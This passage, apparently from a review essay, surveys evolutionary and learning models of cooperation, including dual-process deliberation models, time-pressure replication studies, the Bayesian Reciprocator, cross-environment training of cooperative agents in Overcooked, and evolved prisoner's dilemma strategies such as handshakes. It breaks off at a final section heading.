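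Bear and Rand also concluded that selection never favors agents that defect by intuition and deliberate to cooperate. In their model, deliberation only reduces cooperation with strangers. Jagau and van Veelen (2017), in *A general evolutionary framework for the role of intuition and deliberation in cooperation*, showed that this conclusion depends on the assumption that all deliberation costs are equally likely. If the costs cluster around a typical value, evolution can produce "dual-process defectors", which defect by intuition but switch to cooperation when they see that they will interact with the same partner again.

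The shape of the distribution of deliberation costs matters because deliberating in order to cooperate benefits an agent only if its partner has deliberated too. Suppose b is 4, c is 1 and p is 0.2, and everyone defects by intuition but deliberates in 80% of encounters. The gain from deliberating is then 0.2 × (4 − 1) × 0.8, or 0.48. If costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this gain exceeds the cost in only 48% of encounters. Once everyone deliberates only that often, the gain falls to 0.29, and the decline continues until nobody deliberates. But if nearly all costs are close to 0.3, a gain of 0.48 exceeds almost all of them, so agents deliberate more often and cooperation in lasting relationships becomes stable.

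Jagau presented another possibility from this work at the PhD Lunch Seminars in Amsterdam (2016). If the model includes the separate rounds of a repeated game, players may wait to see whether the interaction continues instead of guessing or deliberating. This is close to the flexibility that Zimmermann and Efferson found missing from the earlier model.

Jagau and van Veelen's result means that evolved behavior could fail in either direction when carried over to a new setting. If they had no time to think there, dual-process cooperators would cooperate too much and dual-process defectors too little. Which kind evolves depends partly on how much thinking reduced fitness in the original setting, which a payoff matrix does not show.

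### What people do under time pressure

The best-known human test is based on the social heuristics hypothesis, which David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak proposed in *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* (2012). They argued that people form intuitions from what usually works in daily life. For many people that is cooperation, since they keep meeting the same colleagues and neighbors. In an anonymous one-shot game that intuition no longer fits, so deliberation should push people toward keeping the money, and those who decide quickly should give more.

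The laboratory counts as a new setting here, although the hypothesis mostly concerns habits that people learn during their lives. Rand, Greene and Nowak had participants play a game in groups of four and told them either to decide in less than ten seconds or to wait at least ten. Participants under time pressure gave more. However, about half of them missed the deadline, and the main analysis excluded everyone who broke the time limits.

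*Does Intuition Cause Cooperation?* (2014) later reported experiments that found no such effect. Rand then combined 51 studies with 15,850 participants in a meta-analysis. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Cooperation, Fast and Slow*, promoting intuition increased cooperation by 17.3% in games where cooperating could not benefit the player, but made no significant difference in games where it could. The hypothesis predicts this pattern, but the results varied widely between studies.

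Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017) ran a more direct check in *Registered Replication Report*. Twenty-one laboratories in twelve countries repeated one of the original experiments with 3,596 participants, following a preregistered plan. Rand advised on the design. Each participant received $4, or a similar amount in local currency, and chose how much to put into a common project. The experimenters doubled the contributions and divided them equally among the four group members, so each contributor got back only half of their own contribution.

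The table shows how much more the time-pressure group gave than the group that had to wait, in percentage points of the maximum contribution.

| Who is in the analysis | Original experiment | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone assigned to a group | 8.6 | −0.37 |
| Only those who kept to the time limits | 15.31 | 10.37 |

The comparison in the second row is misleading, although it looks like a successful replication. In the replication, 65.9% of the time-pressure group answered too late, while only 7.5% of the other group answered too early. People who decide quickly tend to give more whether or not anyone hurries them, so leaving out the slow participants from one group raises that group's average even if time pressure has no effect. Bouwmeester and colleagues concluded that the results fit this kind of selection bias and no causal effect of time pressure.

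Including everyone avoids the bias but can hide a real effect, because most of the time-pressure group missed the deadline. This probably doesn't explain the whole result. If time pressure had raised giving by 10 points among the third who met the deadline and had no effect on the others, the overall difference should have been about 3 points. Studies that limited deliberation in other ways have not resolved the question either. *Cognitive load decreases cooperation and moral punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game* (2021) found that people cooperated less when a second task occupied their attention, although its players could also punish each other.

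The replication counts against the claim that intuition is more cooperative than deliberation, at least when a deadline makes people rely on intuition. It bears less on the broader idea that cooperation is a heuristic. Delton and colleagues' agents have no fast and slow modes of thought, and in the first set of simulations they cooperate despite having concluded that the game is one-shot. People who behaved like these agents would give just as much after thinking it over.

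A misplaced heuristic is only one explanation for why people give in one-shot encounters. *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?* gives the example of tipping a waiter in a foreign country you never plan to revisit, and describes rival theories that attribute such generosity to selection between groups and to cultural norms. Someone who cared about the waiter would leave the same tip, so telling a heuristic from a cooperative goal requires situations where the two lead to different choices.

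## The case that selection across many games produces general cooperation

When a population plays only one game, selection doesn't favor a general ability to cooperate over a rule that happens to suit that game, because both earn the same payoff. If the games keep changing, the narrow rule starts to fail and the general ability can gain an advantage. On this reasoning, the third view holds that the variety of situations under selection determines how far cooperation carries over. Much of the theory comes from economists who asked why evolution would produce preferences instead of fixed responses.

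### Why changing situations favor preferences

Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, considered individuals that choose repeatedly between gambles without knowing the odds. Suppose a forager can search either of two places. An inherited instruction to search one of them works only while that place is better. A forager that inherits a value for each kind of food can try both places and settle on the one that yields more, even if its ancestors never saw either. Economists call such a set of values a utility function. Robson argued that individuals whose utility function reflects their expected number of offspring can adapt quickly to any odds, using only a simple rule of thumb and no beliefs about probabilities. Conversely, any rule that does best under all possible odds must behave as if it contained this utility function.

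Tit-for-tat ignores payoffs, so it doesn't adjust when they change. An agent with a utility function would adjust, although it might do so by defecting.

A player's best choice in a game depends partly on what the other players want. In *The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication* (a 2014 working paper, published in a journal in 2016), Robalino and Robson asked when evolution would favor players who learn what others want. In the simplest version of their model, one player chooses left or right, and a second player then picks one of the two outcomes on that side. Each player knows what every outcome is worth to itself but not to the other player. New outcomes keep appearing, and each game uses four chosen at random.

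Suppose the outcomes on the left are worth 4 and 1 to the first player, and those on the right are worth 3 and 2. Left is better for the first player if the second player prefers the outcome worth 4, and otherwise right is better. A "naive" player treats every new game as unlike any other, so it has to guess. A sophisticated player may have seen players in the second role choose between the same two left-hand outcomes in an earlier game and can apply that knowledge here.

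The sophisticated player has less to learn because there are far fewer pairs of outcomes than games. With 100 outcomes there are 4,950 pairs, but 100 million ways to fill a game's four positions. Suppose that when there are n outcomes, players play about n² games before a new outcome appears. By the time there are 100 outcomes, they have played fewer than a million games, so they have met less than 1% of the possible games, although they have had many chances to observe the typical pair.

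Robalino and Robson proved that sophisticated players who make the best use of this knowledge eventually take over the population, even if learning slightly reduces their fitness. The proof requires new outcomes to arrive at an intermediate rate. If they arrive too quickly, nobody can keep up. If they arrive too slowly, naive players have already met nearly every game, and the fitness that sophisticated players lose by learning may give naive players the advantage.

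Players in this model evolve skill at predicting others, which doesn't have to make them kinder. Robalino and Robson illustrate this with vervet monkeys. A monkey on the losing side of a fight sometimes gives the alarm call for a leopard, and all the monkeys scatter. The caller may know that the others fear leopards and be exploiting that fear. Players in the model likewise end up choosing what is best for themselves, assuming that later players will do the same. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma where players move in turn, both therefore defect. Variety can thus select for flexible behavior without selecting for cooperation.

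The model also limits how new a situation can be. The order of play never changes, and players already know what each new outcome is worth to them. Robalino and Robson acknowledge that evolution could not deal with unrestricted novelty.

### Playing several games with limited thought

In *Analogies, adaptation, and anomalies*, Samuelson (2001) modeled decision makers who limit how much reasoning they do by keeping a stock of analogies and applying whichever seems to fit best. When an interaction is important and clearly different from others, they develop a model that fits it closely, so they appear rational. When it is rare, unimportant or similar to something more familiar, they may apply an analogy that doesn't fit. An agent that has played many games could therefore still misjudge a new one, particularly if it resembles a game the agent knows well.

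In *Can Game(s) Theory Explain Culture?*, Bednar and Page (2005) have agents play several games at once. Each strategy is a small finite state machine, and its number of internal states measures how much thought it requires. Agents can save effort by reusing parts of one strategy in another. All six games offer a cooperative and a selfish action but reward them differently. In one, a pair does best by taking turns being selfish, and in another, both players do best by always being selfish.

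Bednar and Page describe two communities that both play the prisoner's dilemma but differ in the other game they play, and that end up using different strategies in the dilemma. An agent used to a game where selfishness is best for everyone could save effort by being selfish in the dilemma too, even if it does worse there. Bednar and Page relate this to experiments in fifteen small-scale societies, where people whose livelihood depended on cooperation, such as whale hunters, tended to play more cooperatively.

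This complicates the third view, because exposure to many games could spread selfishness as easily as cooperation, depending on which games the agents play and which matter most. A strategy borrowed from another game also resembles the heuristics of the second view, since the agent uses it without checking whether it suits the new game.

*Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same concern about effort. A separate heuristic for every interaction may take so much effort that evolution favors agents that consistently pursue one utility function, which can give weight to other players' payoffs. Both conclusions could hold, depending on how many games an agent plays. If it plays only a few, borrowing a rule takes little effort and the mistakes may be tolerable. As the number of games grows, a general preference comes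 to require less effort than a long list of rules.

### An agent that values others like itself

Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, built an agent with such a preference and tested whether it could spread. They call it the Bayesian Reciprocator. "Theory of mind" is the psychologists' term for the ability to explain behavior by what others believe and want. The Reciprocator, i, chooses the action with the highest expected value of

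Uᵢ = Rᵢ + Σ Bᵢⱼ · Rⱼ, summed over every other player j.

Rᵢ is the Reciprocator's own payoff, Rⱼ is the payoff of player j, and Bᵢⱼ is the probability the Reciprocator assigns to player j having the same utility function. The Reciprocator values player j's payoff almost as much as its own when this probability is close to 1, and hardly at all when it is close to 0.

Suppose a player can either pay 1 to give another player 3 or keep its money. The Reciprocator gives if 3 × B is more than 1, where B is the probability it assigns to the other player also being a Reciprocator. It therefore gives when B is more than a third. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues start B at 0.5 to encourage early cooperation, and report that the results don't depend on the exact value. The remaining probability is divided equally among the other types in the population. In the main simulations these are a Selfish player,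 who values only its own payoff, and an Altruistic player, who values everyone's payoff as much as its own.

After each action, the Reciprocator updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule. It multiplies each type's probability by the chance that a player of that type would have taken that action, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Players sometimes choose an action at random by mistake, so no single action rules out any type.

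Suppose two Reciprocators, Alice and Bob, meet in this game, and mistakes happen 2.5% of the time. A mistake is a random choice between the two actions, so each type takes the action it didn't intend about 1.25% of the time. The table shows the probabilities, calculated from the formula, that Bob assigns to Alice's possible types after different opening moves.

| What has happened | Reciprocator | Selfish | Altruistic |
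|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Alice gives | 66% | under 1% | 33% |
| Alice keeps | 2% | 96% | 1% |
| Bob keeps, then Alice keeps | 66% | 33% | under 1% |
| Bob keeps, then Alice gives | 2% | 1% | 96% |

The same action leads to different conclusions depending on what came before. If Alice keeps her money in the first move, she is probably Selfish. If she keeps it after Bob has kept his, she may be a Reciprocator who has concluded that Bob is Selfish. Tit-for-tat responds to every defection in the same way, whatever came before it.

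This also allows two Reciprocators to recover from an accident, whereas two tit-for-tat players would keep retaliating. If Bob keeps his money by mistake, Alice keeps hers in return. Bob still thinks there is a 66% chance that she is a Reciprocator, so he gives next time. His gift raises Alice's estimate of the chance that he is a Reciprocator from 2% back to 50%, and she starts giving again.

To interpret Alice's move, Bob needs to know what she believes about him, which depends on what she thinks he believes about her, and so on. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid this regress by having each pair keep one shared set of beliefs, the ones an outsider would hold after seeing everything both players had seen. The method works as long as both players have seen the same things.

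### A different game every time

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the Reciprocator in the Game Generator, which produces a new decision for every interaction. Each interaction has two or three players, one of whom decides. The decider can do nothing or choose from a random number of possible gifts with different costs and benefits. A gift that costs the giver c gives the recipient c + b, so the recipient always gains more than the giver loses. Some gifts are free.

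Actions have no labels such as "cooperate," and the number of options varies, so tit-for-tat can't be used until someone decides which gifts count as cooperation. The Reciprocator doesn't require that decision because it compares the payoffs of the available actions directly.

The evolving population had ten players. At each step, the program picked one at random to copy another player's type, and higher-earning players were more likely to be copied. Once in a thousand times, the player changed to a random type instead. In most experiments, 2.5% of actions were mistakes.

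When pairs played only one or two games, Selfish players did best. With three or more, Reciprocators became the most common type. With nine games per pair, they outcompeted Selfish players as long as fewer than 30% of actions were mistakes. At higher error rates, they needed more games per pair, because players needed more evidence to identify one another's type. Reciprocators also increased cooperation, since populations in which they were common earned more overall.

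In another set of simulations, no pair met twice, but players could watch one another's interactions. Biologists call cooperation based on such observation indirect reciprocity. The Reciprocator needed no modification, because it updates its beliefs the same way whether it takes part in an interaction or only observes it. It became the most common type once players observed enough of each other's actions, and could do so even when more than 20% of actions were mistakes.

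Errors of observation did much more damage than accidental actions. Even when every player watched every interaction, Selfish players won once the rate of misperception reached 7.5%. Players' beliefs still agree after someone gives or keeps by accident, because everyone sees the same event, but an observer who misreads an event forms beliefs that differ from everyone else's, and nobody notices. For example, Alice may rightly refuse to help Carol, who is Selfish. If Bob has mistaken Carol for a generous player, he will see Alice's refusal as selfish and may stop helping Alice. Such mistakes might be common outside a simulation.

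Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also entered the Reciprocator in the ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, against tit-for-tat, win-stay, lose-shift and several other strategies. Without the Reciprocator, the most successful cooperative strategy was win-stay, lose-shift when players moved at the same time, and Forgiver when they took turns. Forgiver defects only after it cooperates and its partner defects. The Reciprocator, unmodified, did best in both versions under nearly all the conditions tested. Cooperation among the simpler strategies broke down when more than 10% of moves were mistakes, but the Reciprocator still won when 20–30% were.

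This is strong evidence that one agent can cooperate across a range of games without a separate rule for each. However, all the games in the generator have the same form, in which one player chooses how to distribute benefits. None requires two players to act together, and every player knows exactly how each action would affect everyone. In an open-ended environment, an agent would have to discover its options and their consequences.

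### What selection had to choose from

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues wrote all the player types themselves. Mutation could turn a Selfish player into a Reciprocator in one step, but it couldn't produce a utility function that wasn't already on the list. Selection therefore favored a general cooperator that the researchers had already designed. Axelrod's genetic algorithm, by contrast, started from random strings and evolved something like tit-for-tat.

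The role of variety is also uncertain. The Reciprocator won in the repeated prisoner's dilemma too, so its success in the Game Generator doesn't prove that many games are needed to select it. A direct test would start two populations from the same simple strategies, let one evolve in a single game and the other in many, and then place both in games new to them. The simulations instead test whether a general cooperator can spread once it exists.

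The cooperation is also narrower than "general" suggests. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues describe the Reciprocator as a "parochial cooperator," since it values only players it takes to be like itself. In the last row of the table, Bob keeps his money and Alice gives anyway, so he concludes that she is Altruistic. His probability that she is a Reciprocator falls to 2%, and he stops giving to her but still accepts her gifts.

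Withholding help from unconditional cooperators may help Reciprocators survive. Among tit-for-tat players, unconditional cooperators can spread by chance and let defectors in, but this is harder when Reciprocators don't help them. In a world with many kinds of cooperative agents, though, the same habit could prevent useful cooperation, because an agent that cared about others for different reasons, or to a different degree, might not count as the same type.

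Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also argue that nobody can imitate a Reciprocator's behavior without adopting it. This is plausible for the types they tested, but a player could act exactly like a Reciprocator for eight games and then make no gift in the ninth and last. Its partner would have no later game in which to respond, so on average the imitator would earn more against Reciprocators than they earn against each other. The population in the Game Generator didn't include such a player.

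In *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, García and Traulsen (2025) explain why omissions like this matter. In many models, researchers choose a few strategies by hand, and this choice can determine whether cooperation evolves. A common model of the repeated prisoner's dilemma contains tit-for-tat, always-cooperate and always-defect. Two of the three can cooperate, so the set favors cooperation before selection begins. When García and Traulsen included every strategy that responds to the opponent's last move, cooperation still evolved, but less than it did with only those three.

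The choice made a bigger difference in a game where players could contribute to a shared fund, refuse to contribute, or stay out and receive a small guaranteed payoff. In the original model, which had four strategies, only cooperators could punish, and they could fine only those who didn't contribute. Punishment became common and supported cooperation. Cooperation collapsed in a later model with 24 strategies, where anyone could punish anyone. It recovered in a version with nine strategies, where players who stayed out could neither punish nor be punished. The result therefore depended on an assumption about who could punish whom, which anyone applying the model to a new setting would have to check.

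A third example bears more directly on the Reciprocator. In models of indirect reciprocity, players decide whether to help others based on their reputations, and a norm determines how each action affects a reputation. If everyone uses the same suitable norm, cooperation can be common. García and Traulsen describe what happens when norms evolve too, which increases the number of strategies from 4 to 64. Players can behave alike and earn the same while judging others differently, so their norms drift by chance and cooperation collapses. Mutation can't change the Reciprocator's way of judging others separately from the rest of its strategy. If it could, the Reciprocator might face the same problem.

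García and Traulsen distinguish between explaining how cooperation emerges among selfish agents and designing an agent that can benefit from cooperation. They argue that a designed agent has to work with others that have different utility functions, because anyone who could ensure that all agents had the same one could simply require them to cooperate. The Reciprocator is a promising design by this standard, but its reliance on partners of its own type is a serious weakness.

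They also suggest that machine learning could reduce the bias from hand-picked strategies. A learning algorithm searches the behavior the available actions allow, so researchers don't have to list strategies in advance.

### Many kitchens or many partners

Learning agents also make it easier to test breadth directly, because researchers can train some in one environment and others in many. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) compared agents trained with many partners in one environment to agents trained with copies of themselves in many environments. The agents then had to work with unfamiliar partners without further training, which is what "zero-shot" means.

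The simplest test used a small grid with two green squares. Two agents received a reward when they stood on different green squares and a small penalty for each step. Agents that trained only with copies of themselves on one layout settled on a convention, such as red going up and blue going down. The convention failed when a new partner had learned the opposite one. Training with varied partners helped agents adapt on the original layout, but they failed when the squares moved.

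For the remaining agents, Jha and colleagues randomized the starting positions and the green squares in every episode. These agents learned to work with new partners even though each had trained only with copies of itself. They scored 0.931 on the other agents' training layout, which they had never seen. A player that responded perfectly would score 0.955.

The larger experiment used Overcooked, a game in which two players prepare and deliver food in a shared kitchen. The program could generate about 10¹⁷ different kitchens, all solvable. Every agent trained for the same 3 billion steps. Jha and colleagues then paired the agents with new partners in 100 unfamiliar kitchens. Agents trained with two leading methods that varied the partner but not the kitchen scored zero in all 100, while agents trained across many kitchens did far better.

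Jha and colleagues think that agents trained in one kitchen learn sequences of movements, such as going to the third square from the left, instead of the structure of the task. Training in many kitchens makes such sequences useless, so the agent has to learn that it must cook onions and deliver them. The third view rests on similar reasoning, but applies it to evolution instead of learning.

Eighty people also played with the agents in two of the hardest standard kitchens. The broadly trained agents had never seen these kitchens but scored higher than agents that had trained there with a population of partners. They scored lower than the best specialized method, which had also trained there. Yet people rated the broadly trained agents above the specialists on seven measures of cooperation, and found them more adaptable and less frustrating. These agents also bumped into people less often.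 This may have lowered their scores if they were giving way to players who weren't working efficiently.

When Jha and colleagues gave broadly trained agents another 100 million steps in a single kitchen, the agents worked better with new partners there but did worse in unfamiliar kitchens. The extra training was only about 3% of what they had already received. Developers who fine-tune a language model on a few games could face a similar trade-off.

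The experiment doesn't show whether breadth makes agents willing to cooperate, because both players always received the same reward and neither could gain by letting the other down. The agents only had to work out how to help. In a prisoner's dilemma, an agent might understand its partner perfectly and still defect. Testing willingness to cooperate requires rewards that conflict, as in the social dilemmas where other researchers have tried learning agents with new partners. The kitchens also differed only in layout, with the same rules and goal throughout.

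Jha and colleagues also raise the possibility that similar training might produce a machine capable of harming unfamiliar people in many different situations. They say researchers have not studied this well. The vervet's false alarm illustrates the same concern, since an agent that learns to predict others in many settings can use that ability for or against them.

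## New opponents and new payoffs inside the prisoner's dilemma

The smallest changes to the setting keep the prisoner's dilemma and replace only the opponents or the payoffs. An evolved strategy can always play after such a change because it already has a move for every possible history. The open questions are whether it still cooperates and whether cooperating still benefits it.

### A rule that fitted eight opponents

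Most of the populations that Axelrod evolved against eight fixed opponents in 1987 developed the main habits of tit-for-tat. They kept cooperating after three rounds of mutual cooperation, defected when the other player defected without provocation, and cooperated again once the other player had made amends.

In the eleven runs that produced first-move defectors, the median rule scored at least 450 points, compared with 428 for tit-for-tat. After defecting on the first move, these rules went on to cooperate with most opponents. They lost some cooperation with two of the eight opponents but more than made up for it by exploiting one, which no entry in the original tournament had managed to do.

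The gain depended on that victim. Axelrod kept the eight opponents in fixed proportions, so the victim never became rarer, however badly it scored. He noted that if its share had depended on its score, the evolved rules would have destroyed the basis of their own success. Probing also scores poorly against less forgiving opponents. In a 151-move game against a player who cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever, a rule that opens with a defection earns at most 5 + 150 × 1 = 155 points, while tit-for-tat earns 453.

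Axelrod chose the eight because scores against them predicted scores against the whole field very accurately, but he showed this only for programs that nobody had fitted to them. Fifty generations of selection on those scores could easily weaken the correlation, much as coaching for an exam makes the exam a poorer guide to ability.

All forty runs used the same settings, so the same environment produced both reciprocators and exploiters. Axelrod found that a population rarely abandoned reciprocity once it had settled on it. A mutant that defected first scored worse right away, and it did not yet have the later moves it needed to use what it learned about its opponent.

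### Scoring a strategy against every possible opponent

Axelrod could only guess how his evolved rules would do elsewhere. Chong, Tiño and Yao (2008), in *Measuring Generalization Performance in Co-evolutionary Learning*, proposed a way to measure it. They define the generalization performance of strategy i as its average result against all M strategies in the game:

Gᵢ = (1/M) Σ Gᵢ(j), summed over every strategy j.

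With two moves and a memory of one round, there are only 32 deterministic strategies, so a computer can play them all. With three levels of cooperation there are 59,049, and with four there are about 17 billion. For large games, Chong and colleagues therefore average over N opponents drawn at random. If L is the distance between the worst and best possible results, the chance that this estimate misses the true value by ε or more is at most

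L² / (4Nε²).

When payoffs run from 0 to 5, a sample of 1,000 opponents gives an estimate within 0.25 points of the true value at least 90% of the time. This guarantee does not depend on the number of possible strategies, so the same sample size would be enough for 17 billion of them.

Chong and colleagues applied the measure to coevolution, in which the members of a population play only one another. They used twenty strategies, 300 generations and payoffs of 5, 4, 1 and 0, and repeated each experiment thirty times. The table shows results for the highest-scoring member of the population.

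| Game | Measure, against all strategies | Random start | After 300 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two moves | Share of opponents outscored | 52% | 19% |
| Two moves | Average payoff per move | 3.06 | 2.81 |
| Three levels of cooperation | Share of opponents outscored | 60% | 52% |
| Three levels of cooperation | Average payoff per move | 2.87 | 2.85 |

In the two-move game, evolution made the strategies worse against outsiders. Once everyone cooperated, unconditional cooperators could spread by chance, as they do among tit-for-tat players. They make up 12.5% of all strategies in this game, so mutation kept producing them, and the population drifted toward them. With three levels of cooperation, they make up only about 1%, and the drift was much weaker.

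The fall from 52% to 19% looks worse than it is. Tit-for-tat never outscores anyone, so a population of perfect reciprocators would score zero on that measure. Average payoff is a fairer measure, but it favors defection. In long games against all 32 opponents, always-defect averages 3.0 per move, tit-for-tat 2.75 and always-cooperate 2.0. This is because many of the 32 respond poorly or not at all to what the other player does, and defection is the best reply to them. A high average against every possible strategy therefore shows competence, which may include a readiness to exploit other players.

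Chong and colleagues also built a test set of strong opponents by searching large samples of strategies for the best ones. Evolved strategies did worse against these than against random opponents.

Variety within the evolving population can help, though mostly at the group level. *Relationship between generalization and diversity* (2009) reports that when a population splits into specialists that can beat different opponents, it can generalize much better than any one member. To use this, a player must pick the right specialist for each opponent. A lone agent in a new setting would first have to identify its opponent, and Axelrod's exploiters had to defect on their first move to do that.

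A more direct approach is to change what selection measures. In *Improving generalization performance in co-evolutionary learning*, small samples of random test strategies guided the search, and generalization rose steadily instead of fluctuating. *The performance profile* (2016), however, found that in the prisoner's dilemma and the board game Othello, players evolved against random samples coped well with mediocre opponents, while coevolved players did better against strong ones. Selection against a broad sample thus prepares a strategy for the opponents in that sample, and random sampling produces few strong ones.

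### Training against the published strategies

Researchers have designed many strategies over the decades, and these make a more realistic sample of opponents. Harper and colleagues trained lookup tables, state machines and neural networks against more than 170 of them. They then ran a tournament of 176 strategies 50,000 times, with 200 moves per match. Trained strategies took the first eleven places, and tit-for-tat won none of the runs.

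The three best strategies always cooperated on the first move, settled into mutual cooperation with other strong players, and retaliated quickly against weaker ones that defected. Always-defect won far more individual matches, about 162 of 175, but didn't come near the top on total score. Selecting for payoff against many partners therefore favored cooperating with most of them.

This cooperation can be fragile. One of the trained strategies, which came tenth, bases each move only on the previous round. It always cooperates after mutual cooperation, 52% of the time after its partner alone defected, 12% of the time after mutual defection, and never after it alone defected. Paired with an unconditional cooperator, it cooperates in every round as long as neither player makes a mistake. If it defects once by accident, it will then defect again under its own rule, and it keeps scoring 5 points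 a round until another accident breaks the pattern. Tit-for-tat would return to cooperation on the next move.

Harper and colleagues ran a tournament in which 5% of moves were flipped. A strategy designed for noise came first, followed by two that had trained with noise and three that had not. Some strategies therefore still scored well when noise was added, but scores do not measure how often a player exploited a patient partner.

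The tournament also drew on the same library as the training, so few of the opponents can have been new. In *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2020) varied the opponents by drawing random groups from 195 strategies for more than 11,000 trials, and played each group under four sets of rules. Strategies from Harper and colleagues' study took ten of the top fifteen places under the standard rules, so their success did not depend on one particular mix of opponents. Winners of earlier, smaller tournaments were no longer among the top strategies. No strategy did best under all four sets of rules, but one state machine trained with noise was always in the top five. Its counterpart trained without noise fell from second place to fourteenth when moves could go wrong.

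Glynatsi and colleagues found that strategies did best when their cooperation rate matched the tournament's overall rate. A fixed rate of cooperation will therefore suit only some populations. The random groups were still made up of familiar opponents, though, so they did not test how strategies do against unfamiliar ones.

### Cooperation reserved for copies

Knight, Harper and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms*, trained state machines to take over a population rather than to maximize payoff. They used the Moran process, in which one player at a time reproduces, with a chance proportional to its payoff, and its copy replaces a player picked at random. This repeats until only one strategy is left. Each training run began with half the population playing the candidate strategy and half playing one of 150 opposing strategies,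 and the candidate's score was its chance of taking over.

Two of the three machines trained this way evolved a handshake that nobody had programmed. One opens with cooperate, cooperate, defect. If its partner plays the same three moves, it cooperates from then on, for as long as the partner does. The other plays cooperate, defect, defect against a copy of itself and then cooperates. It defects against nearly every other strategy, and the few exceptions happen to use a similar opening or recover after a failed one.

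Members of a resident population can recognize one another by a handshake, an opening sequence of moves that includes one or two rounds of defection. A newcomer that doesn't know the sequence gets almost no cooperation, so the handshake protects the population well. Knight and colleagues found that the strategies best at resisting invasion used handshakes. The best invaders had been trained for total payoff. They rarely defected first and cooperated with many kinds of partner, but they were worse at resisting invasion.

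The third machine has no handshake. It cooperates with any partner that cooperates and stops only after a few defections. Knight and colleagues trained it with a 1% error rate and the other two without errors, so noise may have prevented a handshake from developing. The evidence for this is thin, because the third machine also has half as many internal states and trained in a smaller population. In addition, at a 1% error rate two copies would complete a three-move handshake without an error about 94% of the time.

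Handshakes are a clear case of cooperation that fails to carry over to new opponents. Machines in the evolved population cooperate almost completely with each other, but the same machines, unchanged, would defect against most opponents from outside it, including those that would have kept cooperating.

### When the payoffs evolve as well

Changing the payoffs doesn't change how a memory-one strategy plays, but it can change which strategies survive. *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2014) models strategies and payoffs that change together. Each simulated player inherits a strategy, made up of four probabilities, and a benefit b and a cost c for the donation game. Mutation can alter the strategy or the payoffs. Bacteria that share an iron-gathering molecule are somewhat similar, because one mutation can change how much a cell contributes and another can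 change how much it gains from the shared supply.

The crucial assumption is a trade-off, in which a larger benefit comes with a larger cost:

b = γc + k.

The main simulations use γ = 1.25 and populations of 100 that start with b = 3 and c = 1, so k = 1.75. Cooperation becomes common while the payoffs stay fixed, but once they can mutate, both b and c rise and defection takes over.

The reason is that selection acts on one quantity while cooperation depends on another. In a cooperating population everyone earns b − c, so mutations that raise this difference spread. With γ above 1, the difference grows as c grows, but the ratio b/c falls. Stewart and Plotkin worked out which strategies are "robust," meaning that selection favors no mutant that tries to replace them. Write p(CD) for the probability of cooperating after the player cooperated and its partner defected, and so on. A strategy that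 cooperates with its own copies is robust if

p(DC) < (b/c)(1 − p(CD)) and p(DD) < (b/c − 1)(1 − p(CD)).

Win-stay, lose-shift has p(DD) = 1 and p(CD) = 0, so it requires b/c above 2, the same threshold given earlier. For a tit-for-tat player that forgives a share g of defections, both conditions reduce to g < 1 − c/b. The table lists values calculated from their formulas at successively higher points on the trade-off. Its last two columns give the share of all self-cooperating and all self-defecting strategies that are robust.

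| c | b | b − c | b/c | Forgiveness must stay below | Robust cooperators | Robust defectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 67% | 71% | 13% |
| 5 | 8 | 3 | 1.6 | 38% | 26% | 27% |
| 10 | 14.25 | 4.25 | 1.43 | 30% | 18% | 32% |

The reward for mutual cooperation rises from row to row, but fewer cooperative strategies can resist invasion. Average payoffs in the simulated populations often fell as this reward rose.

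Cooperation stayed stable when Stewart and Plotkin let the benefit b rise and held the cost c constant. The collapse occurs only when costs rise along with benefits. They argue that this is common in nature, but a modeller has to establish it case by case.

They also let mutation reduce the harm to a cooperator whose partner defects. After cooperation had collapsed, selection favored this protection until cooperating against a defector earned a higher payoff than defecting. The game then had the payoff ranking of Chicken, and most populations took turns cooperating and defecting. A forecast based on the original prisoner's dilemma would have gotten both the strategies and the payoffs wrong.

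### Opponents that stay predictable

Cooperation can also collapse when the payoffs stay fixed. In *Critical dynamics in the evolution of stochastic strategies*, Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami (2010) kept the payoffs at 5, 3, 1 and 0 and varied how fast the opponents changed. Their 1,024 players occupied a grid, and each played its eight neighbors once per step for 500,000 steps. At every step, the program replaced a fraction of the players with offspring of others, and mutation sometimes reset one of an offspring's five inherited probabilities to a random value.

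When mutation and replacement were slow, populations evolved to cooperate. The typical strategy cooperated 99% of the time after mutual cooperation but only 23% after a partner exploited it. Above a critical mutation rate, populations evolved to defect. When Iliopoulos and colleagues abruptly switched the mutation rate between the two ranges, the population switched between cooperation and defection, and then switched back.

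They explain this by predictability. A conditional strategy is useful if a partner's last move helps predict the next one. Frequent mutation fills the neighborhood with strategies that selection has not yet tested, and defection is the safer reply to a player whose behavior is hard to predict. Axelrod's coevolving populations also lost cooperation at first, while most strategies were still random. If this explanation is right, a longer memory should help, and cooperation did survive higher mutation rates when strategies used the last two rounds, and still higher rates when they used three.

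The results on fast replacement are weaker evidence for predictability than the mutation results, because fast replacement also shortens relationships. If 1% of players disappear at each step, two neighbors can expect about fifty rounds together, but at 10% they can expect about five. This has the familiar effect of lowering the continuation probability w. Mutation changes who the partners are without changing how long they stay.

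The experiment tested what evolves under each condition but did not move a cooperator from a stable population into an unstable one.

### What the evidence decides between the three views

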